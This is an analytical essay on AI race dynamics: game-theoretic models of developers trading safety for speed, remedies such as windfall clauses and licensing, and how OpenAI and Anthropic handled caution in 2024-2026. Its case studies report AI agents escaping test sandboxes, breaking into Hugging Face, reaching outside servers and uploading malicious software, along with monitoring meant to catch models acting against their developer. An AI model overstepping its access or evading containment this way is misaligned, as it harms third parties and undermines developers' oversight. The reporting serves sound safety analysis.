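This is true for any risk below about 97%. If successful AI added only 20 years of life, the same calculation would allow a risk of up to 33%. The 97% figure depends on a cure for ageing, but even 33% is probably more risk than most people would accept.

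It also assumes a choice between launching now and never launching. When Bostrom allows safety to improve over time, waiting often becomes worthwhile. People with an average of 40 years left to live have a 2.5% chance of dying in each year of waiting. If launching now had an 80% chance of success, a year's delay would have to raise that to about 82% to make up for the people who died in the meantime. In Bostrom's results, the best delay is usually less than ten years, unless the risk starts very high and falls slowly. A long wait isn't worthwhile if safety improves so fast that a short one is enough, or so slowly that waiting gains too little.

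A constant 2.5% death rate overstates the harm of a short delay, because most people's chance of dying is low until they are old. About 170,000 people die each day, or about 62 million a year, which is roughly 0.8% of the world's population. At that rate, the chance of success would only have to rise from 80% to about 80.6% to justify waiting a year.

Bostrom deliberately counts only people who are already alive. Extinction would also prevent all future generations from existing, and someone who gives them much weight could accept a far longer delay to make their existence more likely. Houlden (2024) also found support for waiting in *'The AI Dilemma'*, which extends Jones's model to let a pause improve safety. After Houlden corrected an error in the code in 2025, pausing was the best choice in some of the cases.

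Under many of the assumptions Bostrom tries, the best plan is to develop the capability quickly and then pause briefly before full deployment. But the developer loses revenue every month it pauses, while most of the added safety benefits other people.

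## How competition between developers changes the decision

A developer without rivals weighs its profit from deploying the AI against its own share of the losses a disaster could cause. If it has a rival, waiting may let the rival take the market, and may not prevent a disaster, because the rival could cause one too.

Suppose two developers have each built a system that isn't yet safe. Each can deploy now or wait until it has finished its safety work. The market is worth $100 billion. If both wait, they deploy safe systems and split the market. If only one deploys now, it takes the whole market, but there is a 10% chance of a disaster that destroys the market and costs each developer $100 billion. If both deploy now, they split the market, and each system carries a separate 10% risk of disaster, so the chance of at least one disaster is 19%.

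| | B waits | B deploys |
|---|---|---|
| A waits | A: $50 billion, B: $50 billion | A: −$10 billion, B: $80 billion |
| A deploys | A: $80 billion, B: −$10 billion | A: $21.5 billion, B: $21.5 billion |

A is better off deploying whatever B does. If B waits, A expects to make $80 billion by deploying and $50 billion by waiting. If B deploys, A expects to make $21.5 billion by deploying and lose $10 billion by waiting. The same is true for B, so both deploy, although each would make more than twice as much if both waited. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) attributes this view of the competition to people who favour racing, and argues against it.

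An outcome is stable if neither developer can gain by changing its choice alone. The next table varies the prize and each developer's loss from a disaster. All amounts are in billions of dollars.

| Prize | Loss in a disaster | Both wait | Deploy alone | Wait alone | Both deploy | Stable outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 50 | 80 | −10 | 21.5 | Both deploy |
| 100 | 420 | 50 | 48 | −42 | −39.3 | Either |
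| 100 | 500 | 50 | 40 | −50 | −54.5 | Both wait |
| 200 | 500 | 100 | 130 | −50 | −14 | Both deploy |

Waiting becomes a stable outcome for both developers once a disaster would cost each of them four times the prize, and it is the only stable outcome above 4.5 times. In the last row, both deploy even though each expects to lose $14 billion, because a developer that waited while the other deployed would lose $50 billion.

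These thresholds apply only if the second deployment adds to the risk. If the risk were 10% whether one developer deployed or both, a developer whose rival was deploying would gain by joining in, however terrible the disaster. AI Impacts makes the same point about people who care about humanity, saying that holding back seems to achieve little if they believe others will deploy dangerous systems anyway.

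### Racing to the Precipice

Developers can also choose how much safety to give up. In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman model a race in which each team gets a random capability between 0 and a maximum called μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. Only the winner's safety level affects the chance of disaster. If the winner chose 0.7, its AI has a 70% chance of succeeding and a 30% chance of causing a disaster.

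A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e. Armstrong and his co-authors call e "enmity", and it measures how much a team minds losing to a rival. A team doesn't care who wins if e is 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster if e is 1.

Take two teams with μ and e both at 1, neither of which knows anyone's capability, including its own. They choose the same safety level, s, so each wins half the time. If one team lowers its safety by 0.01, its chance of winning rises by one percentage point, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e. But in the half of cases where it would have won anyway, a disaster is now one point more likely. It therefore keeps cutting safety until s × e equals one half. With e at 1, both teams settle on a safety level of 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50%. For n teams, the result is:

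safety level = μ / (e × n), up to a maximum of 1

The formulas for better-informed teams give these chances of disaster when μ is 1.

| Teams | e | Know nothing | Know their own capability | Know everyone's capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Information about capability raises the danger because a team that knows it is weak, or that a rival is close behind, has more reason to cut corners. More teams usually raise it too, except when capability matters much more than risk-taking and each team knows only its own capability. In that case, with μ at 5 and e at 0.5, the risk falls from 3% with two teams to 1.3% with five, because only weak teams take risks and the most capable of five is rarely weak.

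Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn also found in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* that when an industry's resources are split among more firms, the firms put less of those resources into safety and more into speed.

### The Suicide Region

Ordinary investment theory suggests that uncertainty should make companies wait. Suppose a factory costs $100 million to build and will be worth either $180 million or $60 million, with equal chances. A company that builds it today expects to gain $20 million. If the company instead waits a year to learn the factory's value, and builds only if it is $180 million, it expects to gain $40 million. But if a rival would take the market during that year, the company would gain nothing by waiting and should build now.

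*The Suicide Region* (Tan, 2025) applies this reasoning to a race between two countries to deploy AGI. In earlier models of patent races, enough uncertainty could make both sides delay, partly because a company that waited avoided the cost of a failed technology. In Tan's model, waiting doesn't protect the follower, because a disaster caused by the leader hurts the follower just as much.

Let V be the value of a safe AGI, π the chance that it is safe, I the cost of investing and D the loss each side suffers in a disaster. The follower receives a share S of the value. Then:

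leader's payoff = (1 − S) × π × V − (1 − π) × D − I

follower's payoff = S × π × V − (1 − π) × D

The disaster term is the same in both lines, so it cancels when a player compares leading with following. Suppose π is 80%, I is $10 billion, D is $1 trillion and the winner takes everything. Leading is better than following if AGI is worth more than $12.5 billion, but deploying has a positive expected value only above $262.5 billion. Tan calls the range between these two values the suicide region. If AGI is worth $100 billion, the leader expects to lose $130 billion but deploys anyway, because it would expect to lose $200 billion by following.

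If D doubles, the lower limit stays at $12.5 billion and the upper limit rises to $512.5 billion, so a worse disaster enlarges the region. Tan's revised version, *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, emphasises this result.

The model also assumes that both players care only about expected value and that safety improves with research time, at a diminishing rate. But the result depends mainly on assuming that if one player doesn't deploy, the other will, at the same moment and with the same chance of disaster. Tan compares leading only with following, not with both players holding back. If one side's restraint meant that nobody deployed yet, the $200 billion expected loss would count against deploying. The same reasoning applies in Tan's own comparison with nuclear deterrence. A country that doesn't strike first survives, so a more destructive war makes a first strike less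 attractive. The model therefore describes a developer that is certain its rival is about to deploy well, but it doesn't show that the rival must deploy.

Beliefs about safety can make the race worse. If each developer thinks its own system has an 80% chance of being safe and its rival's only 70%, letting the rival go first adds another $100 billion in expected losses. This gives the people most worried about disaster the strongest reason to go first.

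### What a larger prize does

*Racing to the Precipice* sets the value of the prize at 1, so its size in dollars has no effect. Profit matters only through e, the fraction of the prize a team loses if another team wins. If a team values a safe AI at $100 billion whoever builds it, and would make another $100 billion by building it itself, e is 0.5. Two teams that know nothing about capabilities then take no risk in the example. If the winner's profit rises to $300 billion, e becomes 0.75 and the chance of disaster rises to 33%.

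Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, finds a similar effect in a model of three laboratories that divide their compute between research, safety and customers. A laboratory that arrives early is more likely to win a commercial prize, but each also owns a business that it keeps whoever wins. In the baseline, the prize makes up half of the industry's total value, the laboratories put 50% of their compute into research, and the chance of catastrophe is 75%. Gan assumed the 75% figure, taking it from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. If the prize makes up a quarter of the value, research falls to 8% of compute and the risk falls to 49%. If it makes up three-quarters, research rises to 95% and the risk to 81%.

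The model leaves out what laboratories earn from customers while they compete, so it measures the incentive to be first but not the incentive to make $97 an hour on each copy.

How steeply profit rises with capability also matters. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, let two firms change speed whenever they like. A safety threshold advances steadily, and a disaster becomes possible whenever the more capable firm is ahead of it. Let g be the speed of safety progress as a fraction of the firms' top speed, α the rate at which a firm's profit grows with its own capability, and β the rate at which its profit shrinks with its rival's. If the risk of disaster is constant above the threshold, the result depends on two cutoffs:

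- below (1 − g) × (α − β), the firms can't sustain a joint slowdown;
- above (1 − g) × α, they can slow down together, and racing at every point is no longer stable;
- between the two, either racing or slowing down can be stable.

With g at 0.5, α at 2 and β at 1, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1, so a disaster rate of 0.9 allows either outcome. If α rises to 3, the cutoffs become 1 and 1.5. The disaster rate of 0.9 is then below both, and the slowdown collapses. But if both firms earned twice as much at every level of capability, nothing would change.

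A profit of $850 billion a year therefore creates a race only to the extent that the winner gets much more than the loser and the developers would lose too little in a disaster to be deterred. In the two-developer table, doubling the prize restarts the race only because the loss stays at $500 billion instead of growing with the prize.

### When a lead lets the leader slow down

In *Racing to the Precipice*, if every team knows every other team's capability, the leader's safety level equals its lead divided by e. If e is 0.5 and the lead is 0.3, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.6. To win, the second team would have to choose a level below 0.3, which would give it less than a 30% chance of success. Letting the leader win is worth 0.6 × 0.5, or 0.3, to the second team, so it gains nothing by taking the risk. With a lead of 0.5 or more, the leader can choose complete safety and still win.

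Fudenberg and Koh reach a less reassuring conclusion because the follower in their model keeps advancing. A leader may pause to let safety catch up, but the pause also lets the follower close the gap. In one of their examples, a leader that expects its rival to race forever gets a payoff of 0.3396 by slowing down for a while and 0.3448 by racing at once, so it races even though the difference is only 1.5%. If it expected the follower to slow down too after catching up, pausing would be better. A leader that is already far ahead of the safety threshold keeps racing in either case, because waiting for safety to catch up would take too long.

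### Objections to the race models

Real developers differ in capability, money and caution, and a well-funded leader might be able to wait. But the firms trailing it may become more reckless. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports a game in which pairs of people repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development. The game lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each further round. Falling behind pushed players towards the unsafe choice. A game can't show how a company's board would behave, but the result is evidence against the hope that a trailing developer will simply give up.

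Safety might also attract customers. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei describes Anthropic's aim as making safety "something on which AI companies compete". In the first two-developer table, this would work if 40% of the market waited for the safer system. A developer that deployed alone would then expect $44 billion instead of $80 billion, less than the $50 billion it would make if both developers waited. Customers have good reason to wait if an unsafe system might leak their data or ruin their work. They have much less reason to pay to avoid harming strangers, who would be most of a disaster's victims. Amodei himself argues in the essay that investing in prevention is no longer enough and that developers must also slow down.

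Several developers already sell AI, so the winner may not take everything. In Tan's example, however, giving the follower 10% of the value raises the threshold for a race only from $12.5 billion to $15.6 billion. Gan gives a laboratory that is a year ahead of two equal rivals a 55% chance of the prize, instead of 33%. That is enough to sustain the race in the baseline, without assuming that the winner takes everything on arrival.

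Price competition could weaken the race further. If competition between two developers selling the same thing would eliminate their profit, a developer whose rival had already deployed would lose $19 billion by deploying too, but $10 billion by waiting. The first to deploy would still have the market to itself for a while, though, so each would want to be first.

Believing that there is a race may create one. *Against racing to AGI* argues that a country that races makes its opponents more likely to race, so it can't treat their behaviour as fixed. *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, a LessWrong post by a philosophy teacher, also rejects the usual framing and lets readers enter their own estimates of the chance of disaster. The objection is strongest when neither developer would gain by changing course alone, whether both are waiting or both are deploying. If the prize is $100 billion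 and the loss is $420 billion, a developer should wait if it thinks there is at least a 57% chance that its rival will wait, and deploy otherwise. If the loss is $100 billion, deploying is better even for a developer that is sure its rival will wait.

### Agreements to slow together

In Gan's baseline, a rule that bound all three laboratories would cut the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 6% and lengthen the most dangerous stage of development from 18 to 69 months. If one laboratory adopted the same slow pace alone, its rivals would reduce research only from 50% to 35% of their compute, and the risk would fall to 57%. A voluntary pledge wouldn't hold, because each laboratory would gain by speeding up again.

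Fudenberg and Koh are more hopeful, because the firms in their model can respond to each other. Each firm slows down knowing that if either breaks the agreement, both will race from then on. This works if a disaster is likely enough that both prefer the slowdown to a permanent race, and if cheating is detected quickly. A firm that can hide its progress for six months can build up six months of extra lead before its rival reacts. In the middle range of risk, the agreement can hold only if the delay in detection stays below a certain limit. Their earlier paper, *Racing to Ruin* (2026), found that racing forever can become self-enforcing when firms can barely observe each other.

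This seems to contradict *Racing to the Precipice*, in which information makes things worse. But the teams in that paper choose their safety level once and can't make deals, so they can only use information to judge how close the competition is. Firms that can react to each other can also use it to enforce promises. Outside evaluators working inside each company could supply that information. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, lists such evaluators and a speed limit among the principles that Amodei proposed for legislation in November.

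Six American companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes its commitments as voluntary, and *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies are to hire external auditors by December 31. Gan points out that the accord doesn't limit speed, so each laboratory would gain as much as before from going faster. Audits could still lower the risk by making laboratories spend more on safety. But in Gan's model, raising safety's share of compute from 5% to 25% lowers the risk only to 54%, partly because the laboratories respond by racing faster.

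An agreement also has to be legal. In September, four subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, alleging that the companies had illegally agreed to slow down and so reduced what customers got for their money. Huamani (2026) reports in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* that the plaintiffs don't object to each company slowing down on its own, which achieves the least of any kind of restraint in Gan's model. Amodei had asked the government to enable talks on such an agreement. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) oppose an exemption from competition law, and a cartel could use safety as an excuse to raise prices. A government that set the pace itself would avoid much of this problem, because the companies wouldn't need to agree on anything.

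Developers in other countries could ignore such a rule. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) reply in *How to pace the US frontier* that slowing American companies would also slow Chinese ones, because the American models that Chinese companies could imitate or steal would be less capable. That would help only while American companies remained ahead.

### The windfall clause

Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed the windfall clause in 2020. A company that signs it promises to give away a large part of any extraordinarily high profits it earns from AI. Since no company knows yet whether it will earn such profits, the expected cost of signing is low.

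In the first two-developer table, a clause that gave away 75% of the prize would make waiting stable, because the remaining $25 billion would be a quarter of what each developer could lose. Giving part of the prize to the losing developer works better, because it lowers the winner's payoff and raises the loser's. If the loser received 40%, the developers would wait.

Tan treats the clause as this second kind of arrangement, and calculates that the race ends if rivals share the value equally. In the $1 trillion example, the suicide region disappears once the follower's share exceeds about 49%. But because only the leader pays the $10 billion investment, equal shares would make each rival prefer that the other go first, even once the system was safe. To prevent this, the agreement would have to refund the leader's costs.

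The clause works only if every developer that might win signs it, and if a court or government can collect from a company that may by then be extremely powerful. It also has to define profit so that the winner can't avoid paying by spending the money on more chips. A clause that applies only to extraordinary profits also doesn't discourage developers from racing for ordinary ones.

Tan's other remedy is to make the leader pay for a disaster. The formula in the December 2025 version gives a required liability of zero when the winner takes everything, which can't be right, because the race is worst in that case. Solving the model's equations again gives a liability of $1 trillion in the example, on top of the $1 trillion the leader would lose anyway, and few if any developers could pay that.

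### Mandatory licensing

A government could instead require the leading developer to license its technology to rivals. Developers would then lose less by coming second, and a six-month lead would be worth less. Gan analyses an extreme version in which every laboratory publishes its capabilities research immediately. In this case, no laboratory can get ahead, so they stop competing for the prize. Each laboratory's research also advances all the others' work, so each takes the whole added danger into account and slows to the pace they would have chosen together.

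If publication comes six months late, the leader keeps a six-month advantage and much of the reason to race. Keeping research private has the same effect, but published findings also reach foreign competitors. Licensing also requires a fee that is hard to set. If the fee is too high, the leader keeps most of the gains, and if it is too low, nobody will want to fund the research.

Licensing a finished system can also increase the danger it is meant to reduce. In the two-developer example, a second deployment of an unsafe system raises the chance of disaster from 10% to 19%. A regulator would therefore have to check that the system was safe before ordering its developer to share it, and that each company receiving it used adequate safeguards.

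## What AI companies have done when profit and caution conflicted

The race models predict that developers will rarely give up sales to be careful, and will accept limits mainly when their rivals do too. OpenAI and Anthropic have faced this choice often enough since 2024 to allow a rough check of this prediction. The sample is small, and much of it comes from the companies' own announcements. Outsiders may never learn of releases that a company quietly rushed or held back.

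### OpenAI's two pauses

After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI stopped its most advanced models from running code or using internet-connected tools in its research clusters. It then reviewed each kind of work to decide whether it could safely resume. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) also describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model practises tasks and earns rewards for good results. The pause covered the latest models OpenAI meant to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold when it published the announcement on August 18.

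A second pause followed within weeks. On September 20, an agent working on a search task used a gap in OpenAI's network filters to reach a public chatbot on the internet. The monitoring system raised an alarm within 15 minutes, according to *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), a report in the Beijing business newspaper 北京商报. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until October 1, as it explained in *Managing frontier AI risk*. It also abandoned the training run that had produced the agent and planned a new one with more measures against such behaviour.

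Neither pause stopped sales. 北京商报 notes that ChatGPT and OpenAI's paid service for software developers ran as normal in September, and the August measures covered only training and internal research. OpenAI wrote that its new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", but gave no figure.

By the earlier estimate, Anthropic's lead was worth about $2 billion to $4 billion a month. If OpenAI's lead was worth as much, and the two pauses shortened it by their full 25 days, the pauses cost OpenAI roughly $1.7 billion to $3.3 billion. The true cost was probably lower, because OpenAI could continue some of its research and would have needed much of the security work anyway.

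A shortage of compute may have further lowered the cost to OpenAI of halting training. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reported on September 11 that OpenAI had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200-a-month plan because its Astra model was using so much capacity. When OpenAI halted training nine days later, it freed chips that could have served paying customers, if it was able to move them to that work.

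The monitoring that OpenAI introduced over the summer will cost it more in the long run than the pauses did. OpenAI estimates that monitoring takes about 20% as much compute as the work it covers. Without spare chips, OpenAI would have to cut that work by about 17% to make room for the monitoring. Anthropic's newer classifiers add only 1% to compute, but they are designed to catch customers misusing a model, while OpenAI's system is designed to catch models acting against OpenAI. Safeguards against a disobedient system therefore seem to cost much more than safeguards against misuse, and OpenAI accepted that cost.

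The pauses are good examples of a developer slowing its research after an accident, but they are weaker evidence about wide deployment, because OpenAI kept selling the models it already had. The pauses also protected its business. An agent that breaks out of a test can damage OpenAI's own systems, and another incident like the one at Hugging Face would have brought more lawsuits and perhaps stricter laws.

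OpenAI has since tried to make such checks routine. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on September 28, it argued that developers should have to document their safeguards before continuing any advanced reinforcement learning run. By November it required one review before a model moved from research to staff use and another before release. Requirements like these can impose caution before an accident, but OpenAI can change them because it set them itself.

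### Releasing Astra and delaying its successor

On August 7, OpenAI concluded that its Astra model might have reached the Critical level for hacking, the highest in its safety policy. It confirmed the rating in *Path to Astra*, published on September 1. With the right tools and access, the model could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI was selling Astra by September 11.

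This was consistent with OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, which allows the company to release a dangerous model once safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risks, though at the Critical level it also requires safeguards during development. A high danger rating therefore sets conditions on release rather than banning it. The highest rating did not keep a valuable model off the market for long, but OpenAI did add safeguards, and whether the release was reckless depends on how well they work.

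Later in September, OpenAI did delay a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it "didn't quite meet the bar", said its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). The new version was more persistent in finishing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh that against unauthorised behaviour.

Customers pay for persistence, so this is the clearest case of OpenAI delaying sales for safety. The amount at stake was still modest, because customers could keep paying for the existing Astra and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November, about seven weeks later. An agent that exceeds its instructions is also a worse product for its buyer, so a harder test would be a model that served its buyers well and endangered only other people.

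OpenAI also announced the delay under unusual scrutiny, the day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump. Sometimes the government has asked for restraint directly. *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026) reported that in June the Trump administration asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 in stages, with access approved customer by customer. A release staggered at the government's request is weak evidence of what a developer would choose on its own.

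### Shorter tests before release

Some earlier cases fit the prediction better. The Washington Post reported in July 2024 that OpenAI had squeezed safety tests of GPT-4o into about a week to meet a May launch date, and had invited staff to a launch party before the testing began. OpenAI replied that it had not cut corners but conceded that the launch had been stressful for its teams.

In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside groups only days to test new models, down from several months in the past. OpenAI said automated tests had made the process more efficient. That explanation is plausible, since software can run thousands of tests overnight, but people still need time for work such as investigating a strange result. METR, which tested OpenAI's o3 before its release that month, said it had done its evaluation in a relatively short time.

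METR's remark is first-hand evidence that testing time was limited, while the newspapers relied mostly on anonymous sources. This evidence shows that a developer spent less time on safety work when a competitor might have released a model first, at a stage when an error would probably have done the developer little harm. It doesn't establish that a longer test would have found a danger the shorter one missed.

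### Commitments that depend on rivals

The companies' written commitments closely match the race models. In April 2025, OpenAI announced that it "may adjust" its safety requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. According to *OpenAI says it may adjust its safety requirements* (2025), OpenAI would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and check that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

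Anthropic made a similar change in February 2026. The third version of its safety policy dropped an earlier commitment to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models. According to *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, Anthropic replaced the commitment with regular risk reports, outside review in certain cases, and goals that it called ambitious but nonbinding. It recast some safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry. That month, it raised $30 billion at a valuation of $380 billion.

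The timing alone doesn't show that Anthropic dropped the promise to please investors. Competition is a simpler explanation. A binding promise to stop is easy to keep while a company is far from the point where it applies, but much harder as that point approaches and rivals keep going. The change is important whatever the motive, because Anthropic removed the commitment most likely to conflict with its profits before it had to honour it.

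When OpenAI paused in August, Anthropic didn't follow. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that Anthropic argued its existing guardrails prevented the kind of behaviour that might require a pause. Yet 北京商报 reports that in July and August Anthropic disclosed three cases in which its models got out of cybersecurity tests because a network at an outside testing partner was badly configured. The models reached real servers and uploaded malicious software to a public code library, and two affected companies noticed nothing until Anthropic told them.

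Anthropic responded by moving about 150 product engineers to security and reliability and pausing non-essential training. If each engineer cost $1 million a year, the total would be $150 million, less than 1% of the company's revenue in the third quarter alone, though the product work they gave up may have been worth far more. The company still diverted effort from sales to safety, again after an accident.

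By October, Anthropic had set out its position to investors in a share filing. Mowshowitz reads the filing as a commitment to let outside evaluators work inside the company whatever its rivals do, but to slow its most advanced work only if the rest of the industry does too. OpenAI takes a similar position. In a December post summarised in *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), it said its training pause put it at a competitive disadvantage and argued that a laboratory holding back alone can fall behind. It wants all developers to prove that their safeguards are adequate before their models pass agreed levels of ability. In *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, OpenAI also asks governments to take steps that "shift incentives".

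Both companies' accounts of their own situation therefore resemble the race models. A company that wanted to avoid slowing down would have reason to make the same argument, since an agreement among all developers is hard to reach. The argument can also be overstated, because in Gan's model a laboratory that slowed alone still made a catastrophe less likely, even though it would probably have lost the race.

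### What Anthropic tells its shareholders

Anthropic warns buyers on the cover of its share filing that it has "a novel capital and corporate governance structure". Its directors have a duty to weigh the company's stated purpose of developing advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit, and that duty lets them give up some profit.

Mowshowitz's review of Anthropic's share filing has a section titled "Anthropic Does Not Fully Maximize Profits", which covers passages warning that the company may give up revenue. But he thinks the company plays down both the danger and its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety, because it wants to look as much like a normal business as possible. A share filing is a poor guide to intentions in either direction. Companies list everything that might disappoint investors, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the warning doesn't commit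 Anthropic to giving up revenue.

### METR's review of the August risk report

In the public version of its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research a great deal, though less than twofold. It was less certain in the private version it gave METR. Its central estimate there was a speedup factor of just under two, and it thought that figure was more likely too high than too low, but it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the two versions.

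METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models in use in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed its own early warning threshold. METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". On November 10, five days after METR published its review, Anthropic announced in an amended share filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress, based on what it expected from future models rather than on what it had observed.

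METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives an uncertainty range of 1.3 to 3 times. With a range that wide, the difference between 1.97 and 2 is trivial as a measurement, but it matters because the public wording left readers more confident than Anthropic was that the company remained below the threshold.

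Commercial motives could have affected the wording in either direction. A company that reported crossing a danger threshold might face new rules and worry its customers. But Anthropic was preparing to sell shares, and investors would probably have welcomed evidence that its AI was speeding up its research. So the episode is better evidence that a company will describe its risks favourably than that it will hide them for money.

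Outsiders also can't check most of METR's conclusion. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential details that might help other developers move faster. That could be a safety reason or a commercial one, since keeping those details secret also keeps Anthropic's products ahead of its rivals'.

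Still, Anthropic chose to give METR this access, and it has published damaging information that no law obliged it to reveal. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, counts the August report in the company's favour for this reason, assuming that it didn't leave out the worst. Earlier outside reviews were less constrained in practice. The October *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) discloses that Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted it but did neither. In May, METR (2026) published both its original review of Anthropic's February report and an updated one, which anticipated changes that Anthropic was expected to make to the report. Outside review can evidently change what a company tells the public, as long as the company keeps agreeing to be reviewed.

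### The resignations

In September 2026, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter reported Coxon's warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, personally estimated the chance of extinction within a decade at more than 10%, but judged the company's current models to be low-risk. The two views are compatible, because a researcher can think that each model released so far is safe enough and that the company is heading towards one that won't be.

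By early October, David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also left, calling the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied, according to Digital Market Reports, that it was strengthening its controls and slowed down when it needed to. The delay of GPT-6.1 Astra, announced shortly before, gives that reply some support. Robinson had an unusually close view of how OpenAI handled safety evidence, so the criticism deserves weight, but it is a general complaint about culture and doesn't identify a release that OpenAI should have stopped.

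Resignations can hurt a company that neglects safety, because experienced researchers are scarce. Siddiqui reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, spoke at a staff meeting in September about possibly pausing jointly with rival laboratories, after several departures and public warnings from former researchers. Staff concern and the summer's security incidents may have contributed to that discussion.

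The longer-term effect could be the opposite, because each departure leaves the next decision to people who worry less. In October, the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio urged safety-minded staff to leave the leading companies. If many did, the companies might lose the people they needed to go faster, but fewer people inside would argue for delay.

### Who controls Anthropic

Anthropic's duty as a public benefit corporation protects cautious directors more than it constrains reckless ones. Under Delaware law, only shareholders can sue to enforce the duty to balance interests, so an outsider harmed by an AI system can't sue under it. In a listed company, the shareholders who sue must own at least 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. Directors meet the duty if they have no personal conflict of interest, inform themselves, and make a choice that some sensible person might approve.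 They could probably defend either a six-month delay or an immediate release.

The company's voting arrangements matter more. Anthropic divides control among several groups.

| Group | Main power | Financial interest |
|---|---|---|
| Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of the board | None |
| The seven founders, through one special share | 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the other directors | None from this share, but they own others |
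| Employees, through special shares | Votes on certain limited matters | None from these shares, but many own others |
| Ordinary shareholders | The remaining 49.9% of general votes, at most | Full |

As Anthropic intended, ordinary shareholders can't force the company to pursue profit, because the founders can outvote all of them combined and the trust chooses most of the directors. A founder could therefore delay a lucrative model without fear of a shareholder revolt.

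Anthropic's governance structure offers less protection if the founders want to go faster. The founders and employees can overrule the trust by acting together, and they would gain from a release because they own a large part of the company. Fortune reported in October that each founder has pledged to give away 80% of their equity, so the founders' financial interest is smaller than their holdings suggest. The founders' special vote ends only after the company that holds it has included fewer than three of them for 90 days. After that, in Mowshowitz's reading, the trust would run Anthropic.

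The trust has used its power to appoint directors, choosing Jay Kreps, chief executive of the software company Confluent, in 2024 and Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix, in 2025. Both have run large businesses and neither made his name in AI safety, which fits Mowshowitz's description of the trust as a good governance body rather than a safety body. There is no publicly known case of the trust removing a director or of its directors blocking a release. The trustees may have agreed with every decision, or they may have settled their objections in private. The trust's strength remains untested until they openly oppose the founders over something valuable.

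### OpenAI's profit cap and what replaced it

OpenAI began as a charity. When it set up a company to raise money in 2019, it limited the first investors' returns to 100 times what they had put in and planned lower limits for later investors. Anything above the limit would go to the charity. If a first investor's $10 million grew to $10 billion, the investor would receive $1 billion and the charity would receive $9 billion.

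The cap worked somewhat like a windfall clause. Investors still had reason to seek returns of up to a hundredfold, but no reason to take extra risks for more. In December 2024, OpenAI said that investors supplying money on the scale it needed wanted conventional shares. In October 2025, it replaced the cap with ordinary shares in a public benefit corporation. The charity, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the shares and the right to more if the share price rose more than tenfold after 15 years.

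The investor with $10 million would now keep the whole $10 billion. The Foundation would also benefit, but only through its own shares. When OpenAI removed the cap, its profits had never been large enough for the cap to limit anyone's income. Four months later, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause, which was also still hypothetical. In April 2025, 12 former OpenAI employees had argued in a court brief that the planned restructuring would encourage the company to cut more corners on safety.

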